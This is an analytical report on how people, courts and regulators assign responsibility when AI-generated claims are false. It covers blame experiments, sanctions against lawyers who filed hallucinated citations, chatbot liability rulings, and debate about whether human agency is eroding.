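The type of model made little difference to how much participants blamed Robin. Chinese participants blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model than for using none, which the researchers had not expected.

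Blame rose in the American sample, as in the British one. The 5.5-point American increase has an adjusted p-value of .128, but it would have been just below .05 without the correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that using AI leaves blame unchanged. It is better evidence that using AI does little to reduce blame, since blame did not fall significantly in any of the three countries. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

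Robin may get extra blame for the model-written post because writing by hand requires thinking about each sentence, which makes a quick skim afterwards less careless. Robin skims the post in every version, so the experiment can't show whether people would give a careful checker more credit. An easy way to test this would be to add a version in which Robin spends two hours tracing every claim to its source.

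### A student or a language model

In *Judgements of research co-created by Generative AI*, Niszczota and Conway (2023) asked 402 Americans to judge a distinguished senior researcher who had delegated part of a project to either a PhD student with two years' experience or a model such as ChatGPT. The researcher credited the help in the acknowledgements. Participants rated five kinds of task, from generating ideas to analysing results, on seven-point scales.

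They found delegating to a model less morally acceptable than delegating to the student, trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects, and expected less accurate work. Each rating was about one point lower for the model. The gap appeared for all five tasks and was largest for testing and interpreting a theoretical framework and smallest for statistical analysis.

These ratings do not measure blame, because nothing had gone wrong. People who thought the work would be accurate also tended to find the delegation acceptable, so much of the disapproval may have come from a low opinion of what models could do. Niszczota and Conway suggest attitudes could soften as models improve. They submitted the paper in May 2023, when only 38% of their participants had tried ChatGPT.

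People also disapprove of using AI for tasks that don't need an expert, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even when they were honest about it and finished the message themselves. Using AI to write code or organise schedules drew much less criticism. Recipients value a personal message partly for the effort behind it, so a perfectly worded apology may mean less to them if it took ten seconds to write.

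Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. In two studies with 399 people, they found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's character. AI-assisted thanks and apologies made senders seem less warm, but AI-assisted brags and messages blaming someone did not. If the label weakens both good and bad evidence, senders should get less criticism as well as less praise, which differs from the credit–blame asymmetry. Both explanations can be right, because a person's character and her responsibility for a harmful post are different things.

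All these judgments depend on people knowing that AI was used. In an experiment with 647 participants, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people formed negative impressions of a writer when they knew a message was AI-generated, but overly positive ones when they were uncertain or had no information. A writer who doesn't mention using AI can therefore keep the credit, which may be another reason so few academic papers disclose it.

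### Blame for the machine

Robin's readers could rate only Robin, but *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) also let people rate the AI. The 746 participants in its main study read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car approached with right of way. The driver's AI assistant, which could warn by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about each party's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

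When the driver crashed, ratings of the driver's responsibility were 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and ratings of the assistant's responsibility were 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with the assistant on, and the assistant's was 137 points higher. With the assistant on, the two were rated about equally responsible for avoiding a crash, but the driver was rated much more responsible for causing one. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

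Participants still described the assistant as more of a tool. To test whether people would treat any tool this way, Longin and colleagues gave 194 others the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI. These participants did not rate the system as more responsible when it was switched on. But they still rated the driver as 17 points less responsible, and the reported interval for this difference excludes zero, although the difference was not significant in the researchers' statistical model. So the AI label clearly affected how people saw the machine, but how much it affected their view of the driver is less clear.

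The assistant's job was to warn the driver, so it makes sense that it got more credit than blame. If the driver crashed anyway, the warning failed to prevent the crash but didn't cause it. People might blame the charity writer's chatbot more, because it supplied the false figure itself.

It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a tool. Longin and colleagues found the same pattern for blame, praise and causal influence, so their participants weren't only describing what caused the crash. But the researchers didn't ask them whether the assistant owed anyone an explanation, or what should happen to it. A person can be angry with an AI and still think only the driver or the manufacturer can be held accountable for the accident.

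### The moral crumple zone

Some people get more blame than their control over events justifies. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or managed it.

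One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes but points out that they had wrong information because of the control room's design, and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

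People can be blamed for an AI's mistakes even when they have only nominal control over it. According to *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, observers hold people more responsible for an AI's mistake if they had the option of taking over, even if they had no time to use it. A workplace rule that staff must review everything a chatbot writes may have a similar effect. If an employee has two minutes to review a page with 40 figures, the rule does little to prevent errors but makes it easy to blame her for them.

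Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found the reverse: students gave an AI some of the blame that would otherwise have gone to a person. Each student messaged a partner to agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. The partner was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which suggested replies that users could send with one tap.

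Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage. When the conversation failed, those on WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, while those on Allo gave their partner 64%. The students' own share was similar in both groups, at 16.5% and 20.1%, and those on Allo gave the remaining 16% or so to the AI. When the conversation succeeded, the AI's share was not significantly different from zero.

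The AI didn't deserve this blame, at least for the partner's side of the conversation, because the partner never used a suggested reply, but the students couldn't know that. They also trusted the uncooperative partner more on Allo, so blaming an AI in part may help people stay on good terms. But an AI loses nothing when it is blamed, unlike Elish's operators, who may lose their jobs or reputations. Someone hurt by an error may also be left with nobody to apologise or put things right.

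### "The chatbot told me"

The charity writer might hope for the same relief if she told her readers that the 12% came from a chatbot. Direct tests of blaming an AI for a published falsehood are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from research on advice.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had received advice from an AI or a human. They rated responsibility on a scale where higher scores meant more for the adviser and less for the person who acted. When people followed selfish advice, the average score was 35.7 for an AI adviser and 37.8 for a human one. This difference is tiny compared with how much individual observers disagreed, which suggests that people can shift about as much blame to an AI adviser as to a human one.

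The excuse may work differently for a false statement. People can tell that an act is selfish no matter who recommends it, but the writer couldn't tell from the paragraph that the 12% figure was wrong. Observers might be more sympathetic to her for that reason, or they might say it is why she should have looked the figure up.

Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) considered situations in which an AI had behaved badly, and in every situation some of them criticised the human as well. They thought users should understand an AI's limits, and asked why the person hadn't just walked away or tried another model. Others blamed the programmer. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common these views are.

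Researchers could test the excuse by telling people about the charity's page and varying the writer's explanation. She could say that she got the figure from a chatbot, a colleague or an out-of-date medical textbook, or give no explanation. The researchers could also tell half of the participants that she had tried to check the figure. If participants accepted the chatbot excuse less readily than the textbook one, even when told she had tried to check, they would be objecting to AI itself and not just to carelessness.

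### Why the results differ

People blamed Robin no less when Robin used AI, but they blamed the driver and the uncooperative partner less. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differed in what the AI did and in how people could assign responsibility.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What people rated | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earp and colleagues | Wrote a whole post | Robin only | Less credit with a standard model, no significant fall in blame |
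| Longin and colleagues | Warned a driver | Driver and AI separately | Less responsibility for good and bad outcomes |
| Hohenstein and Jung | Suggested replies | Shares adding up to 100% | Less blame for the partner |
| Niszczota and Conway | Did part of a research project | Acceptability, trust and expected accuracy | Lower ratings than for using a student |

Making shares of blame add up to 100% can make one person's blame seem to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a reader thinks the writer deserves 80 points of blame for the charity's mistake and her editor 20. The reader then learns about the chatbot and thinks it deserves 40, without changing the other two scores. If the reader has to convert these points into shares of 100%, the writer's share drops from 80% to 57%.

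This probably explains some of Hohenstein and Jung's result, because "AI" was an option only for the students using Allo, but it can't easily explain the whole result. A purely arithmetical effect would also have reduced the students' own share, and the AI would have taken a similar share after successful conversations. But with only 24 or 25 students in each group, these details could be chance.

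*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) has mock jurors divide fault for a harm, both with and without the AI among the parties they can choose. The comparison shows where the AI's share goes when jurors can't assign it to the AI. If most of it goes to the nearest user, that user is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. If it goes to the developer, jurors may have been using "the AI" to mean the company behind it.

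The arithmetic doesn't apply to Longin and colleagues' driver, because participants rated the driver and the assistant separately. The time available probably matters more there. The driver had seconds to react, whereas Robin could have read the post properly before publishing it. Whether a story describes the AI as a tool or an agent may also affect the ratings.

Like Robin, the charity writer had time to check and didn't. So most readers would probably blame her at least as much as if she had carelessly copied the figure from a website, even if they were also annoyed with the chatbot.

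## Who answers when an AI-mediated claim is wrong?

A reader who blames the charity writer can complain, but a court can fine people, suspend them from their profession or order them to pay compensation. Judges also have to give reasons, so their rulings show whom they hold responsible for a chatbot's mistakes and why. Most rulings so far concern legal documents that cite court decisions a chatbot invented.

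### Signing for someone else's words

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it supplied decisions that didn't exist, such as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but hadn't opened any of the cases.

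In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots. Under the rule, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who learns after filing that a claim is baseless can't keep relying on it.

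Under this rule, a signature works as an assertion in the demanding sense that Sparrow and Flenady take from Brandom. The signer commits to defending the contents, whoever or whatever wrote them. Castel saw nothing improper in lawyers getting help from a reliable AI tool, just as they do from students and databases.

A lawyer can make a reasonable inquiry and still miss something, so Rule 11 doesn't punish every mistake. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only for bad faith, which takes more than carelessness. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry at all and lying about a vacation to get more time. Schwartz had looked for the Varghese decision, failed to find it, and kept quiet. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions.

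LoDuca explained that he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. In Hardwig's terms, he believed that Schwartz had good reasons, which is often enough. The lawyers cited an earlier case in which a court had spared an associate who relied on a client's signed statement. But nothing suggests that the associate had any cause for suspicion, whereas LoDuca knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca also told the court that it couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's document to Schwartz without reading it.

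### Rulings from 2026

Invented testimony can be harder to catch than an invented precedent, because nobody can look it up in a public database. Stephen Aarons was the lawyer handling Oscar Sandoval's appeal after a New Mexico court sentenced Sandoval to life in prison for murder. According to the Reuters story *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, published in The Jerusalem Post, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary".

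Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) describes the order that followed. Aarons's brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers, and attributed false testimony to three other people. He admitted that he hadn't verified the brief before signing it and hadn't told Sandoval about the problem. The court held him in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 to a client protection fund, referred him to the disciplinary board, and barred him from appearing before the court in the meantime.

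The court also discarded the briefs and gave Sandoval a public defender, so he can still have a proper appeal. Other clients have done worse. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* describes an Alabama case in which a lawyer admitted using AI, apologised and offered to pay the other side's costs. The court still dismissed his clients' appeal, although they hadn't written or signed anything. It blamed the failure to verify the research, not AI itself.

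In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations in a dispute over a lawyer's fee. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a local lawyer who did not. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that neither local lawyer had reviewed the filings or known about the AI. In June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the out-of-state lawyers $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from the district for two years. She ordered the local lawyers to pay $1,000 each and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

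The local lawyers were in the same position as LoDuca, except that nobody had warned them. NCBarBlog's *The Myth of “Local Counsel”* explains why this doesn't excuse them. Neither Rule 11 nor the rules of professional conduct distinguish between lead and local counsel, and a lawyer can't delegate the duties these rules impose.

Kathryn Williams, one of the out-of-state lawyers, came close to blaming the tool. She said the software was designed only for Texas law, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026). The judge held this against her because it meant she had known the software was wrong for the job. Although she was a partner in her firm, she also ignored its policy, which specifically required lawyers to verify AI citations independently.

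Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but that a Delaware magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

The Delaware court could demand the lawyer's reasons and found them inadequate, but decided not to punish him, so he was answerable without being accountable in the sense of facing a penalty. In Mississippi, Judge Aycock credited both local lawyers for accepting responsibility but still fined them. Courts therefore agree fairly closely on who must answer for a filing, but not on how much an honest answer should reduce the penalty.

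### What lawyers do after someone notices

Many judges consider both the original error and how the lawyer responds once it is found, and the response can be the worse failure. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, compares several orders that illustrate this, which are in the table with the Delaware ruling.

| Case | What the lawyer did about the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People v. Crabill, Colorado, 2023 | Found it before a hearing, kept quiet, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
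| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported | $110,204.38, the largest US figure for a case involving a lawyer |
| Fletcher v. Experian, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Was not forthcoming with the court | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Did not disclose the use of AI or apologise when correcting the errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
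| Delaware, 2026 | Took responsibility | No sanction for the local lawyer |

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the errors in the Ninth Circuit case were later defended as typos. The judges in both the Fifth and Ninth Circuit cases wrote that candour would or might have led to a lighter penalty. The number of fakes and the harm they did also vary between cases, so the table can't show how much the lawyers' responses changed the results.

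It makes sense to reward candour, because a lawyer who admits the problem at once saves everyone from searching for cases that don't exist. But an apology is poor evidence of how careful someone will be next time. Kathleen Wilson, the other out-of-state lawyer in Mississippi, apologised in January 2026 and testified that she hadn't known AI could invent sources. Two months later, she submitted more AI hallucinations to a bankruptcy court in Louisiana.

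### More than 2,000 cases

The most widely cited count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI invented, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to Vaquill, it held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

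In the database's American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases are marked as including a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases that list a dollar figure, the median is $3,000.

In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712. By mid-May 2026, it had doubled to 1,455. By these figures, Charlotin added about five cases a day between December and May, and about the same between May and October. Cases are still accumulating quickly, but the pace has levelled off, at least judging by the dates on which he added them.

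People can agree about who must answer for a document and still not check it. Courts everywhere demand an explanation from the person who filed the claim, yet lawyers keep filing unchecked claims three years after Mata. These sanctions could be read as proof that responsibility is intact or that the norm has stopped working, but both readings treat answering for a document and checking it as the same thing.

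The evidence suggests that people still expect a human to answer for a wrong AI-mediated claim. The Fifth Circuit wrote that ignorance of the risks is certainly no excuse now, if it ever was. Lawyers seem to accept this too. Wilson expected two state bar associations to review her conduct and said she thought that was fair, and both local lawyers in Mississippi reported themselves to the state bar. Even the worst responses tend to assume that a human is responsible. Crabill blamed an intern, which makes sense only if he thought a person should have caught the error.

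These reactions partly fill a gap in the experiments on reliance, which rarely asked people whom they held responsible after showing them their mistakes. But a lawyer facing a judge has good reason to sound sorry. The New Mexico court wrote that Aarons had shown a lack of remorse, although he told Reuters that he was remorseful.

The evidence on whether the norm leads people to check is worse. Besides Wilson, Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. Such people can't claim they hadn't heard of the problem. Judges can also fail to check what they sign. Land (2026) recounts in *Payne v. State* that a prosecutor in a Georgia murder case cited non-existent decisions, and that more of them appeared in the trial judge's order, which the prosecutor had largely prepared.

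Still, a rising count doesn't show that the average lawyer is becoming less careful. If ten times as many lawyers use AI for research and the share who fail to check falls by half, there will be five times as many failures. Charlotin's database can't provide a failure rate because it leaves out the briefs that lawyers checked properly and the fakes that nobody noticed.

The penalties may also be too small to change habits. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600, and the usual fine is $3,000. A lawyer who thought only about money would check only if the chance of a fine was above 20%, and the real chance is surely much lower for most briefs. Suspension and public embarrassment are much worse than the fine, so the true threshold is below 20%. But lawyers who check every citation probably do so mainly because they think it is part of the job, and fines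 can't easily create that attitude in those who lack it.

### A refund in Australia

Outside the courts, whether anyone pays for a false claim often depends on a contract. In August 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department for A$439,000. According to dustincoledata's *Why do AI models hallucinate*, the report cited nonexistent academic papers, misspelled a Federal Court judge's name and attributed made-up quotes to her. After an academic pointed out the errors, Deloitte published a corrected version disclosing that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

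The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed, which should worry anyone relying on them. If the false references had supported the recommendations, removing them should have weakened the case. If they hadn't, it is unclear why they were in the report. The Oregon court in Couvrette called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims. It would be unfair to call Deloitte's correction a cover-up, because it replaced its references openly, but its readers are also left with claims that did not change when the false sources were removed.

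The refund was also a settlement between Deloitte and its customer, the department. The report concerned a computer system used to penalise jobseekers, who had more at stake than the department but no contract with Deloitte. In 2026, EY and KPMG also withdrew reports for similar reasons. Of the 27 citations in EY's report, 16 were invented, misattributed or broken, and an outside analysis found that only five of the 45 in KPMG's checked out. Withdrawing a report stops it from misleading new readers but does not help those who have already acted on it.

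### When the chatbot belongs to the company

In these cases a person or a firm repeated what an AI had produced. When people get a false claim straight from a company's chatbot, they may have nobody to turn to but the company.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

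Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because it would have made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

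laoujin (2026), in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, presents the ruling as one that made the airline honour an invented policy. Strictly speaking, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The award was C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything, because the airline had put the words in front of its customers either way.

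A developer did better in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as someone accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he established within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue.
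- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He hadn't proved negligence, and as a public figure he also needed to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- Walters had suffered no harm for which he could recover damages. Riehl never published the claim.

The two rulings are consistent because the facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy to a customer, who believed it and lost money. In Walters's case, ChatGPT described a stranger to a journalist, who soon stopped believing what it said. Either the second or the third ground alone would have defeated Walters's claim.

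If other courts read the first ground broadly, so that general warnings mean nobody can reasonably take a chatbot's output as fact, a developer could avoid responsibility for almost any false statement by adding a line of small print. But people do take such output as fact. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants overestimated how often models were right even though they knew they were judging an AI. It would be better to limit this ground to readers like Riehl, who had specific warnings and the original document at hand.

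German courts have been more willing to treat AI text as the company's own. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg temporarily banned xAI from repeating a false claim that its chatbot Grok had posted about a campaign group's funding, and treated the post as xAI's statement. That month, a court in Frankfurt heard a doctors' association's complaint that an AI summary above Google's search results misdescribed an operation. The court refused to ban the summary because it wasn't false when read as a whole, but accepted that a false one might be unlawful under competition law.

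AI search summaries weaken the argument that users have chosen to rely on a chatbot, because someone who types a query may only want a list of sources. A November blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quoted a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who had cited an imaginary precedent, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A prosecutor should look up a case however she finds it, but a patient searching for a relapse rate hasn't been trained to check sources.

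### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Walters and Moffatt both had to show that a company was at fault. Under product liability law, an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

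The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither Walters nor Moffatt could have used it. For the harms it does cover, a court can presume a defect if the system is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies can't use contracts to escape liability, and a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

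The directive may not help someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice, because its preamble specifies that information is not a product. The preamble gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples, so the publisher of a digital cookbook isn't liable under these rules if a recipe makes somebody ill.

The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021. The Austrian newspaper Krone had printed a column that recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a severe skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. She could still try to sue for negligence under national law.

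If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue, as in Krone, that the harm came from information. The reply is that a newspaper or an e-reader can work properly while displaying someone else's false sentence, whereas a chatbot produces the sentence itself. An error in that process looks much more like a software fault than a misprint looks like a fault in the paper. I expect courts would find this reply hard to dismiss for a system sold to answer medical questions, but the directive doesn't settle the matter.

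### Is it fair to hold the user responsible?

Most of these rules hold whoever passed on a mistake responsible for it. One objection is that companies sell systems whose errors read just like their correct answers, and advertise them as time-saving, though they save time mainly for people who don't check everything. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers, so courts that punish users for such lapses are punishing them for reacting as most people do. Users can then become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for the companies, which have less reason to improve their products.

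Schwartz's experience in Mata gives the objection some force. When he asked ChatGPT whether the Varghese case was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The specialist tools that lawyers pay for also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents. laoujin reports that 90% of sanctioned filings come from lawyers working alone or in small firms, who often lack research databases and colleagues to review their work.

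The usual reply is that users chose to publish. Believing a chatbot mostly puts the believer at risk, but publishing or filing its claims puts other people at risk, and they usually can't tell where the claims came from. It is fair to expect someone who publishes or files a claim to check it first, particularly when checking is easy. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have looked up a decision by its citation.

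This reply explains why users must answer for what they publish, but it doesn't show that they alone should. If a driver speeds in a car with faulty brakes and hits someone, the driver and the manufacturer can both be at fault. Under the EU directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, even if it contributed to the harm.

The reply also assumes that the user was able to check. That is a safe assumption about lawyers, but not about people representing themselves, who make up more than half of Charlotin's American cases. They can find out whether a case exists, but they may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument. Rule 11 applies to them too, but judges should expect less of them, as its phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" allows.

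Each party can also prevent different mistakes. The charity writer could have caught the incorrect 12% figure by checking a registry, which the developer couldn't have done for every page its users publish. But the developer could make the chatbot express doubt about figures it is likely to get wrong, which would help every user. Holding only users responsible would give the developer little reason to do so.

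The objection doesn't excuse the charity writer. The paragraph gave her no sign of doubt, and the charity had no medical editor, but she knew patients would read the page and she had time to look up the figure. She and the charity owe the reader an explanation and a correction. If the reader skipped the appointment and her illness came back undetected as a result, they may owe her compensation too. Under the reasoning in Moffatt, the charity could not avoid this by saying that a chatbot wrote that part of its website.

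The reader would probably have no product liability claim against the charity, because its page is information, like the column in Krone. She might have one against the developer even though she never used the chatbot, since the EU directive protects anyone a defective product injures. She would need to persuade a court that the 12% was a fault in the software, and that a single wrong figure made the chatbot less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer would have a much better defence if it had tested the chatbot thoroughly on rare illnesses.

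If the reader had asked the chatbot herself, the argument that users chose to publish the text would not apply to her, because she published nothing. She could still have looked for a second source, and a court might reduce her compensation because she didn't. But as the patient, she was probably the least able of everyone involved to recognise that the 12% figure was wrong.

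## Is the idea of human agency itself changing?

Nearly all the courts that dealt with false AI-mediated claims looked for a person or company to answer for them. Some writers expect people to gradually stop looking, and fear they will come to think of knowledge as something that appears in text, with nobody responsible for defending it. A patient who read "12%" might still care whether the figure was right, but she would not think to ask who said so.

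### The case that the idea is wearing away

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic, Roy (2026) argues that chatbots train people to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". Roy thinks that once this becomes normal, it "changes what it means to be human". MIT News quotes Roy's reason, which is that social sanctions, legal penalties and damage to a reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent" whose future can get worse because of what it says, and a language model isn't one.

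Butlin and Viebahn also noticed that chatbots have nothing to lose, but their conclusion was about chatbots, while Roy's is about the people who listen to them. The argument might go like this. People learned to expect someone behind a statement because there nearly always was someone, who could suffer for getting it wrong. If much of what people read comes from chatbots, they will often find no one when they ask "Who says so?", so they will ask it less. They may then stop asking it of human speakers too.

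The thesis depends on that last step. A person can sensibly stop asking who is responsible for a chatbot's sentences and still expect her doctor to explain a diagnosis.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a related argument in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*. She compares AI to a bathroom mirror, which shows a face although there is no second face in the room. In an interview with Nautilus, she said that AI is "undermining our sense of ourselves as responsible and free intelligences". She blames both the automation of thinking and the story people tell about it, that humans are slow and unreliable machines. A review in Comment quotes her view that "we acquire virtues by doing", so people who leave moral and political reasoning to machines get less practice at it. Likewise, a charity writer who never has to defend a figure may never learn how to defend one.

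Vallor doesn't think the outcome is settled. Another review, *The AI Mirror* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, quotes her saying that people "hold the power to resist". She borrows a hopeful example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 that cooking had revived as a valued craft after the microwave made it unnecessary. On her account, then, AI could make people value responsible thinking either less or more.

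### How researchers write about AI

If the idea of a responsible knower is fading, people's language might show it. Poudyal looked for signs of this in 366 titles and abstracts on AI in higher education, published between November 2022 and August 2026. Poudyal counted how often these texts named AI, students, educators, institutions and developers, then searched for verbs about acting, knowing, judging, being responsible and so on that followed one of these names in the same sentence, with at most six words in between. "AI generates feedback" counts as AI acting, but "AI governance" doesn't count as AI governing.

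AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions compared with 1,385 for students. It was the subject of 447 of the verbs counted, 352 of which described actions. Students were the subject of verbs of knowing, judging and verifying 84 times, compared with 29 times for AI. No sentence described AI as responsible for anything, and the only one explicitly about its accountability was a denial that it had any. Poudyal concludes that researchers describe AI as doing a great deal but still expect humans to answer for it, which is roughly the opposite of an erosion of human responsibility.

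AI's lack of responsibility verbs means less than it seems to, because educators had none either. Only four of the 979 verbs counted were about responsibility, three of them for students and one for an institution. If those four had been assigned at random, AI would have received none about 9% of the time.

The findings about duties look more like erosion. Of 166 phrases with words such as "must", "should" or "accountable for", 33 left out who had the duty, as in "Guidance is required". Another 30 gave it to something like a policy or a curriculum. But academics wrote impersonally long before ChatGPT, and Poudyal had no earlier papers for comparison. The sample also could not show much of a trend, since 226 of the 366 texts are from 2026 and only eight are from 2023.

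The other limits are also serious. The study covers a single field and leaves out everything after the abstract. It selected papers about AI, so we would expect them to mention AI most. The word-counting rule misses pronouns and doesn't account for negation. Nobody else has yet repeated the coding.

Developers appeared only 25 times. Even when a writer says that "AI" changed how students get feedback, a company usually made many of the decisions involved. Readers who keep seeing such sentences might overlook the company's role.

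### Dr. A.I. makes an error

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether describing an AI as an agent or an instrument changes whom people hold responsible. They had 122 American students read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the story, several people went to hospital and one died. One version described Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error", while the other described it as an instrument and said the recommendation "was generated by" it. The students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100, and rated their own experience with AI.

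The students held the company most responsible, at 71 on average, followed by the AI at 49 and the patients at 42. The AI's average was nearly the same whether the story described it as an agent (50) or an instrument (49). But students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible when the story described it as an agent, while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor think people who don't know how an AI works are more likely to picture it as a person.

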